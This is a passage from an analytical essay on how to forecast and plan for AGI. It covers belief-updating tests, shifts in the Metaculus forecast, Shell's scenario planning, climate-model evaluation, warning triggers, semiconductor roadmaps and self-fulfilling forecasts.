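The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a more precise test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure a forecast's movement as the square of the change, and the uncertainty in a forecast of p as p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A coherent forecaster's expected squared movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty, so if her beliefs move a lot, she should on average be getting closer to certainty.

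Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance. Next month, METR will publish a result that is equally likely to raise her estimate to 60% or lower it to 20%. Her uncertainty, measured as variance, is now 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

| METR's result | New forecast | Squared movement | Uncertainty left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (50%) | 60% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Weak (50%) | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
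| Average | 40% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The two averages match. To see why they always do, call the change in her forecast e. Her new uncertainty is:

(p + e) × (1 − p − e) = p × (1 − p) + e × (1 − 2p) − e²

Since e averages zero, the middle term vanishes on average, and uncertainty falls by the average of e².

The same equality holds over many revisions. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so a forecaster who starts at 40% should expect a total squared movement of 0.24. If she moves between 40% and 60% ten times, her squared movement totals 0.40 but her uncertainty hasn't fallen, which suggests that she overreacts to news. If she moves from 40% to 100% in six steps of 10 points, her squared movement totals only 0.06 while her uncertainty falls by 0.24. This suggests that she underreacts, because she could have predicted each step from the one before.

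Tetlock said at EA Global that the best forecasters avoid both errors. He warned that correcting people for only one tends to push them into the other.

Neither pattern proves anything on a single question, because the equality holds only on average. Even the coherent forecaster in the table will show movement without a reduction in uncertainty half the time. A forecast can also pass the test without being accurate. Someone who says 40% every month without reading the news shows no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so she passes until the question resolves.

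Forecasts for several horizons can also be checked against each other before the outcome is known. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In the 1988 and 1997 data, people who gave 10% or more for five years usually gave less than this formula implies for the later dates. The nuclear experts, who were also the most accurate, came closest to the formula. This link between coherence and accuracy is encouraging, but the formula is a poor guide to AGI because few people think the yearly chance of AGI is constant. A forecaster who departs from the formula should be able to explain why she expects the risk to rise or fall.

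### Why the Metaculus date moved later

Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. To count, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In August 2025, the median forecast was around April 2027. By July 2026, it had moved about 16 months later, to August 2028. The expected wait had therefore grown by about five months, from 20 months to 25.

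Many people would take this as a sign that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI, or that their earlier forecast was a mistake. Neither has to be true. With a constant hazard, as noted earlier, the median stays equally far away, so it would move 11 months later in 11 months. It can recede faster if the original forecast had a long tail of late dates, as this invented one does:

| Deadline | Forecast in August 2025 | Forecast in July 2026, with no arrival and no other news |
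|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 30% | 0% |
| April 2027 | 50% | (50 − 30) / 70 = 29% |
| August 2028 | 65% | (65 − 30) / 70 = 50% |

This forecaster's median moves by the full 16 months, although she has learned only that the event has not happened yet. A colleague with the same median who had instead given 10%, 50% and 85% for these deadlines should have moved his by only about two months, so a 16-month shift would mean that he had learned something else that made the event seem further off. The median alone doesn't show whether the Metaculus crowd changed its view of AI, because that depends on the crowd's whole distribution in August 2025.

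The drift is also consistent with the rule that forecasts shouldn't move in a predictable direction. That rule applies to the probability for a fixed deadline, before anyone knows what will happen. In August 2025, the first forecaster saw a 30% chance that her probability for April 2027 would rise to 100% and a 70% chance that it would fall to 29%. Weighted by their chances, these average about 50%, which is where she started. Observers who find the question still open in 2026 see only the fall, because the question would have closed if her probability had risen to 100%.

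Augenblick and Rabin's test is no help with only these two readings, 50% and 29%. In any single step that starts at 50%, the squared movement always equals the reduction in uncertainty, so the crowd can't fail the test. The test would need the readings in between, which would show whether the crowd moved steadily or swung back and forth.

A crowd's median can also move without anybody changing their mind, because new people join or old forecasts lose weight. The question requires a Turing test based on the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs, and an AI company has little reason to test its best model on a 1980s video game. Forecasters may have moved their dates because they doubt that anyone will run these tests. During the same 11 months, after all, Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder earlier by more than a year.

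Testing whether Metaculus forecasters update well would require the full forecast histories of many questions from unrelated fields. The sample would have to include questions that closed early because the event happened. If it included only questions that are still open, most of the predicted dates would have moved later, however good the forecasters were.

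## Scenario methods from energy, climate, intelligence and semiconductors

Oil companies, climate scientists and chip makers were planning decades into the future long before Metaculus began collecting forecasts of when AGI would arrive. AI forecasters borrow from all of them, but each method relies on some feature of the field it came from, such as the years it takes to build an oil refinery. AI has only some of these features.

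### Shell before the oil shock

According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), Herman Kahn, who developed scenarios at RAND while studying nuclear war, treated them as hypothetical and saw no use for probabilities. Shell's planners also avoided probabilistic forecasts in the early 1970s and asked only that a story be plausible, Harvard Business Review (2013) reports.

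Their first attempts failed. Pierre Wack, who headed the group, recalls in *Scenarios* (1985) that they built four scenarios for France by combining two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether the government would open up the oil market. Everyone already knew that both were uncertain, so the exercise produced only obvious strategies that conflicted with one another. AI scenarios that simply combine fast or slow progress with one or several leading companies can have the same weakness.

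The planners did better when they looked for what Wack calls predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose effects have yet to arrive. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, it takes no special insight to predict that the effects will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

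To find the equivalent for oil, the team sorted exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by how much revenue they could usefully spend. No country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia could have pumped far more oil, but it had good reason not to, because it would have earned more than it could use. The team concluded that supply would tighten and prices would rise. For contrast, it wrote a scenario in which supply kept up with demand, and showed that this would take three "miracles". One was in exploration, where Shell's staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed. Even with only three independent provinces, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.3³, or under 3%.

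Shell's top managers saw these scenarios in September 1972. In the scenarios the disruption came in 1975, but the real one came in the autumn of 1973. In the months after the presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. Wack decided that scenarios had to change managers' assumptions about how the world worked, and that a good document was not enough.

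The 1973 set therefore treated the shock as the normal expectation. It also included two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could see how much they would regret preparing too early. A new oil facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 years to pay off.

By then, Shell's approach was closer to forecasting than its reputation suggests. The planners did not assign the shock a probability, but they considered it inevitable and ruled out the only two developments they thought could delay it. In effect, they gave it a probability near 100% without a firm date.

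The method's record is hard to judge, because the best-known account is by Wack, who ran it, and mostly concerns one event. He also credits the method with Shell's decision in 1981 to sell its surplus oil before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling after the Iran–Iraq war began. But strategy+business, a management magazine, points to costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s that Shell's scenarios did not prevent. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, add that scenario planning became established at Shell only after training, coordination and a redesign of the company's whole planning system.

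Shell's approach works best where much of the future is already settled. In AI, the closest thing to a predetermined element is a data centre under construction, with its chips and electricity on order. It makes larger training runs very likely over the next year or two, but it does not settle what the resulting models will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues describe computing power as necessary but not sufficient for capability. Scenario writers will therefore find predetermined elements in AI mainly among the inputs, and only for the near future.

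Phantom scenarios are easier to apply to AI timelines. A ministry preparing for AGI in 2030 could ask what it would regret if AGI came in 2035 or 2045. It should also ask about 2028, because the oil shock came earlier than Shell expected.

### Computing power as AI's emissions

Climate modellers do not have to predict how much coal people will burn. Other researchers write emissions pathways, using assumptions about economies and societies, and the climate model works out the warming that would follow. The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) splits a projection into two parts, which gives roughly:

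Warming = warming per unit of forcing × increase in forcing

Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. The first factor comes from the physics in the model, and the second depends on emissions forecasts from outside the model.

This split allows a fairer test of an old model. Suppose a model predicted 0.20°C of warming in a decade, assuming that forcing would rise by 0.40 units. Forcing actually rose by 0.30 units and the temperature by 0.16°C. The model predicted 25% too much warming for the decade because its forcing assumption was too high. Its physics slightly underestimated the warming per unit of forcing, at 0.50°C rather than the actual 0.53°C.

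Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, tested models published between 1970 and 2007 in both ways. They found that most were consistent with the warming that followed, particularly after correcting for errors in forcing. One of the researchers argued on RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, that the models were right for mostly the right reasons. He was judging his own study, but the team has published its data and code.

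*Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, from the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC), plots a selection of these projections both ways. It sets the baseline from the first five years of each projection, so an error in the starting level does not count. Under a similar rule, *AI 2027* would have scored much better on how far AI speeds up research. But many AI forecasts cover less than five years.

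Computing power is to some extent comparable to emissions in climate scenarios, because it is a physical quantity, depends on spending decisions that are hard to foresee, and clearly affects what AI can do. In the February grading of *AI 2027*, computing power was roughly on pace while the other measures lagged on average, so a shortage of chips can't explain most of the forecast's error.

Scorers cannot correct AI forecasts for computing power as precisely as climate scientists correct projections for forcing, because the relationship between computing power and capability keeps changing. Hausfather and colleagues relied on a nearly linear relationship between forcing and temperature, whose slope depends on physics. In AI, if Greenblatt is right that most progress comes from better algorithms, the same computing power produces much more capability each year.

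A modeller could treat progress in algorithms as a second input, but researchers often measure it by how much less computing power a given result now takes. The measure therefore partly depends on the outcome being forecast, so correcting a forecast for it could excuse almost any error.

AI also affects its own inputs more strongly than the climate does. Over a few decades, warming has had little effect on how much fuel people burn, but better AI quickly brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and it helps researchers improve their algorithms. A forecaster who predicts a rapid takeoff because of this feedback can't ask scorers to take the chip supply as given, because her theory was supposed to predict it.

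### Warning lists and failing assumptions

Intelligence agencies have long used lists of indicators to watch for signs of war or collapse. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, an fp21 review by Thomas Scherer of more than 100 books and articles, describes how some of these lists have performed.

In 1994, the CIA set up the Political Instability Task Force to predict civil wars, coups and genocides. Its researchers considered more than 40 indicators and kept four: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination. Using data from 1955 to 1994, they ranked countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004. The highest-risk fifth of countries included 86% of the cases of instability, and the model was right about 81% of the cases in which a country stayed stable.

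Most of the warnings would still have been false if instability was rare. Suppose it breaks out in 20 of every 1,000 cases. The model would flag about 17 of those 20, but also about 186 of the 980 stable cases, so only about one warning in twelve would be right. A government can accept that many false warnings if the response is to send a diplomat, but not if it is to evacuate an embassy.

When researchers later applied the same model to 2005–2014, it identified only 35% of the cases of instability. fp21 concludes that the causes of instability had changed.

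A statistical warning list requires many past cases and causes that stay the same. No country has yet experienced AGI, so nobody can calculate from data which indicators precede it. AI indicators also go out of date faster than the task force's model, which worked well for about a decade. Leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years.

Another project, funded by the US Department of Defense, reportedly predicted several kinds of instability with more than 90% accuracy. But for rare events such as rebellions, always predicting no change was also more than 90% accurate. The project's best model predicted 56% of the changes, all of which that rule would miss. Predicting "no AGI this year" has likewise been right every year so far, but it cannot identify the year AGI arrives.

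Assumption-based planning starts from an organisation's own plan, so it needs no past cases. James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (RAND, 2002) says that many unwelcome surprises come from an assumption that leaders had forgotten they were making. It sets out five steps, which the table applies to a tax authority that relies on accountants to check company returns.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
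| List the assumptions in the plan | An accountant has read every return that an accountant has signed |
| Find those that are both load-bearing (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable | AI bookkeepers could tempt accountants to sign without reading |
| Choose signposts | In spot checks, one accountant in ten can't explain a return |
| Take shaping actions, to keep the assumption true | Fine accountants who sign returns they haven't read |
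| Take hedging actions, in case it fails | Train inspectors to audit AI accounts directly |

In this method, a signpost shows that an assumption is failing, and the authority can use it without estimating when AGI will arrive. That makes the method practical for an organisation that has a plan but no forecasters. The method's success is hard to measure because nobody can count the surprises that a plan avoided.

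The method depends on planners noticing the assumption and on it weakening visibly before it fails. The accountants in the example would probably become careless over a year or more. But if the plan assumes that AI can't forge convincing accounts, an unreleased model could make that assumption false before anyone outside the company that built it knew. Dewar includes a section on linking signposts to warning times, because a reliable signpost is of little use if it appears too late.

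### Triggers that leave time to act

Water managers have to respond to gradual changes with projects that take a long time to build. Many use adaptive pathways, which map possible sequences of measures. A city might raise its river walls now and later either strengthen its flood barrier or build a new one. Planners set a trigger for each decision by working backwards from the point at which the existing defences stop being good enough.

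Suppose a barrier can cope with a sea-level rise of 50 cm, the sea is rising by 0.5 cm a year, and a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build. The city has to decide on a replacement by the time the sea has risen 40 cm. If the rise speeds up to 1 cm a year, the city has to decide by 30 cm. Planners for the Thames estuary use adaptive pathways, and in 2023 England's Environment Agency brought forward its deadline for raising defences upriver of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

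For any trigger to work:

Warning time − reporting delay > response time

Warning time is the time between when someone could observe a signpost and the event it signals. Reporting delay is how long the news takes to reach people who can act, and response time is how long they need to act. Delays can matter even for slow-moving dangers. The Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass killings, found that some data for 2023 were not ready until late 2024. According to fp21, the project forecasts two years at a time so that policymakers still have some warning.

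Anthropic's measure of AI's role in its own research shows how demanding this condition can be. The share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Suppose it started at exactly 1% and grew at a steady exponential rate, which means doubling about every 1.3 months. If a government had chosen 5% as its signpost for AI leading a quarter of the work, the share would have passed that level in May, about three months before the event. But Anthropic did not publish the figures until September, so the reporting delay was four months:

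3 − 4 = −1 month

The government would have learned of the signpost a month after the event, with no time left to respond.

Even with faster reporting, a law would not have been ready in time. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force about 39 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in the meantime, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models. Assuming news took only one month to arrive, the table shows how low the trigger would have to be for different responses to be ready by the time Claude led 26% of the work.

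| Response | Time needed | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A company restricts access to a model | 1 month | 9% |
| A regulator issues guidance | 6 months | 0.6% |
| A parliament passes an urgent law | 12 months | 0.02% |
| A law takes as long as the EU's AI Act | 39 months | Too small to measure |

The first three response times are invented, and growth was probably less steady before February, but the pattern holds for anything that grows exponentially. Flood planners who need more time can set the trigger a few centimetres lower, but AI policymakers who lower theirs soon reach a level that nobody could distinguish from measurement error.

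A government can shorten its response time by doing the slow work first. Parliament could pass a law now whose duties begin only when a named body finds that AI leads 5% of a company's research, which would cut the response time to weeks. But legislators would have to write the duties before they know what the technology will look like, as happened with the AI Act. Earlier signposts, such as the construction of data centres, give more warning but are less diagnostic.

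When planners can't find a trigger that comes early enough, they can look for a policy that doesn't need one. Robust decision making, which RAND developed, compares policies across a wide range of futures and favours those that do well in most of them. fp21 describes an early study that combined 30 uncertain inputs into 1,611 futures to examine how to cut greenhouse gas emissions without harming growth. The researchers found that a carbon tax was worthwhile in every future. Subsidies for low-carbon technology were too, except in futures where climate change did little damage and technology spread easily.

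This method requires a model that can calculate each policy's outcome in each future. Economists have models of carbon taxes, but nobody has a comparable model of how, for example, licensing AI developers would affect the chance of a catastrophe. Without one, analysts would have to guess the outcomes, and running those guesses through 1,611 futures would only make them look more precise.

### The semiconductor roadmap

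The semiconductor industry offers the best precedent for forecasting a fast-moving technology in dated periods. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, which he later revised to every two years. The American Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which set out what each coming generation of chips would require and when. Companies that made equipment for chip factories could therefore start developing it years before their customers needed it.

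The industry kept up rapid progress for decades, partly because companies were trying to meet the forecast. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep to the curve would fall behind. The roadmap's record shows that an industry can organise itself around a horizon divided into periods, but it is weak evidence that an outsider could have predicted the same progress.

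A roadmap like this works when companies agree on what to measure, depend on one another's timing and want the technology to arrive on schedule. This is roughly true of the firms that supply chips, electricity and buildings for AI, so a roadmap for computing power seems feasible. AI capability does not meet the first condition, because no measure of it is as widely accepted as the number of components on a chip.

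AGI arriving on schedule may not be desirable either. A shared target date would help investors and suppliers coordinate, which could bring AGI forward even if safety researchers needed more time. Sarma and colleagues suggest that shared timelines could also help coordinate safety research and regulation. A roadmap for that purpose might list the tests evaluators need to have ready before AI can do a month of research alone, and mark those nobody yet knows how to build.

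### Forecasts that change the outcome

A scenario can affect events even when its writers say it is not a forecast. In February 2026, Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James van Geelen and Alap Shah, who called it a scenario, not a prediction. In it, AI agents replace well-paid professionals, US unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index falls 38% from its peak. Millions of people viewed it, and press reports linked it to a fall in the share prices of large technology and financial companies. Critics said its economics were wrong.

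Share prices move for many reasons, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and so is its direction. The scenario would have delayed the future it described if lower share prices made it harder for AI companies to raise money, but brought it closer if it convinced employers that AI could replace their staff. Some investors apparently treated the scenario as a forecast within days, which undermines the idea that leaving out probabilities prevents readers from doing so.

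Forecasts of AGI can have similar effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same mistakes and reinforce them.

This complicates scoring, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't change the chance of the event. Suppose the true chance depends on the published forecast p, and is 0.1 + 0.8p for a self-fulfilling forecast and 0.9 − 0.8p for a self-defeating one. The table gives the expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

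| Published forecast | Self-fulfilling: chance | Self-fulfilling: score | Self-defeating: chance | Self-defeating: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.90 |

In both cases, 50% is the only forecast that matches the chance it produces. With a self-fulfilling event, the forecaster gets a better score by announcing 0% or 100%, because either announcement makes the outcome easier to predict. With a self-defeating event, the honest forecast of 50% gets the best score available, but it scores no better than a 50% forecast for a coin toss. If a forecaster's warning about an AI-assisted cyberattack leads companies to prevent it, the forecaster gets a worse score because the warning worked.

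Forecasters can avoid some of this by lodging a sealed forecast with a third party, who publishes it after the event, but a sealed forecast can't warn anyone. For a public warning, it is better to give two probabilities, one if nobody reacts and one that allows for the reaction the forecaster expects. Scorers can test the second directly, but they can test the first only if people ignore the warning, as sometimes happens. Wack's team described the coming disruption to the governments of the main oil-importing countries and concluded that they would react only after it happened.

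### Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

There is little evidence that scenarios change planners' decisions. fp21 found good evidence that some forecasting methods improve accuracy, but little beyond anecdotes to show that foresight exercises add anything to ordinary planning. Organisers usually evaluate these exercises by counting publications, surveying participants' satisfaction or looking for mentions in official documents.

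One study compared the foresight practices of 70 firms in 2008 with their profitability in 2015. Firms whose practices matched their needs averaged 16% profitability, compared with 10% for firms whose practices were one level below or above their needs. But well-managed firms may be better at both foresight and making money. Some researchers in this field also work as foresight consultants, which gives them an incentive to find that foresight raises profits.

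Results from public bodies are mixed. The US Coast Guard has run scenario exercises since 1998, with more than 1,000 participants, and some of the planning from the first exercise helped it adapt after the attacks of September 11. In New Zealand, people who had worked on health scenarios in 1997 said 20 years later that everyone had soon forgotten the scenarios. Researchers struggled to find any connection between exercises by Dutch provinces and towns and later policy. A year after a workshop on farming in Mali, 92% of participants said it had helped them build relationships, but the researchers found no obvious change in policy.

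Scenarios seem to change people's opinions. In workshops on infrastructure, participants changed their views of investments according to how useful those investments were in the scenario they had discussed. This is worrying if the scenario was unlikely. It suggests that whoever chooses the scenarios for a government's AI exercise may also influence which policies officials favour afterwards.

fp21 treats the lack of evidence as a reason for caution, not as proof that foresight fails, because practitioners have shown little interest in testing it. Accurate forecasts don't necessarily fare better in government. A follow-up to the American intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament found virtually no evidence that analysts had used even the best forecasts in their reports. The few positive findings on foresight suggest that it helps to have support from leaders and a place in the normal planning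 process, which fits Shell's experience.

### Making scenarios faster

The Canadian government's foresight centre estimates that a study of a complex issue can take 2 to 12 months, fp21 reports. If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by about 40% during a two-month study and eightfold during a twelve-month one, so the longer study would be out of date by the time it was finished.

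Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, propose a quicker process that starts with the "ghost scenario", the future an organisation assumes in its present strategy. Planners identify its assumptions, choose the few that matter most, and write scenarios only to challenge those.

Fazer, a Finnish food company, listed 15 such assumptions from interviews with senior managers. Twenty staff then worked on eight of them in a two-day workshop, and within two months of starting, the team had about half a dozen scenarios. In one, climate change damaged the crops the company depends on, and the company's countermeasures failed. Unum, an insurer in Britain, began in January 2025 and presented its scenarios to executives in March. It tested two assumptions, one about AI's effect on demand for workers and one about how far the government would intervene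 in the economy.

Both companies used language models for research and for drafting the stories. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that this cut the time to produce the written and video versions by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. Two of the four authors work for these companies, and the article does not compare the resulting decisions with those a slower process would have produced. Starting with a narrower question may have saved as much time as the software did.

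Speed also creates risks. Unum showed its executives three-minute videos of life in Britain in 2040, and the team found that these made discussion easier. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that such videos could also make the scenarios seem more likely than they are. Language models can also produce confident-sounding claims that nobody has checked. Unum went back to the original documents for this reason, and Fazer asked outside experts to review its drafts.

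Even two months is a long time when a capability can go from signpost to event in three months. Instead of starting again each time, an organisation could keep its list of assumptions, check it against the signposts every month, and rewrite a scenario only when an assumption fails.
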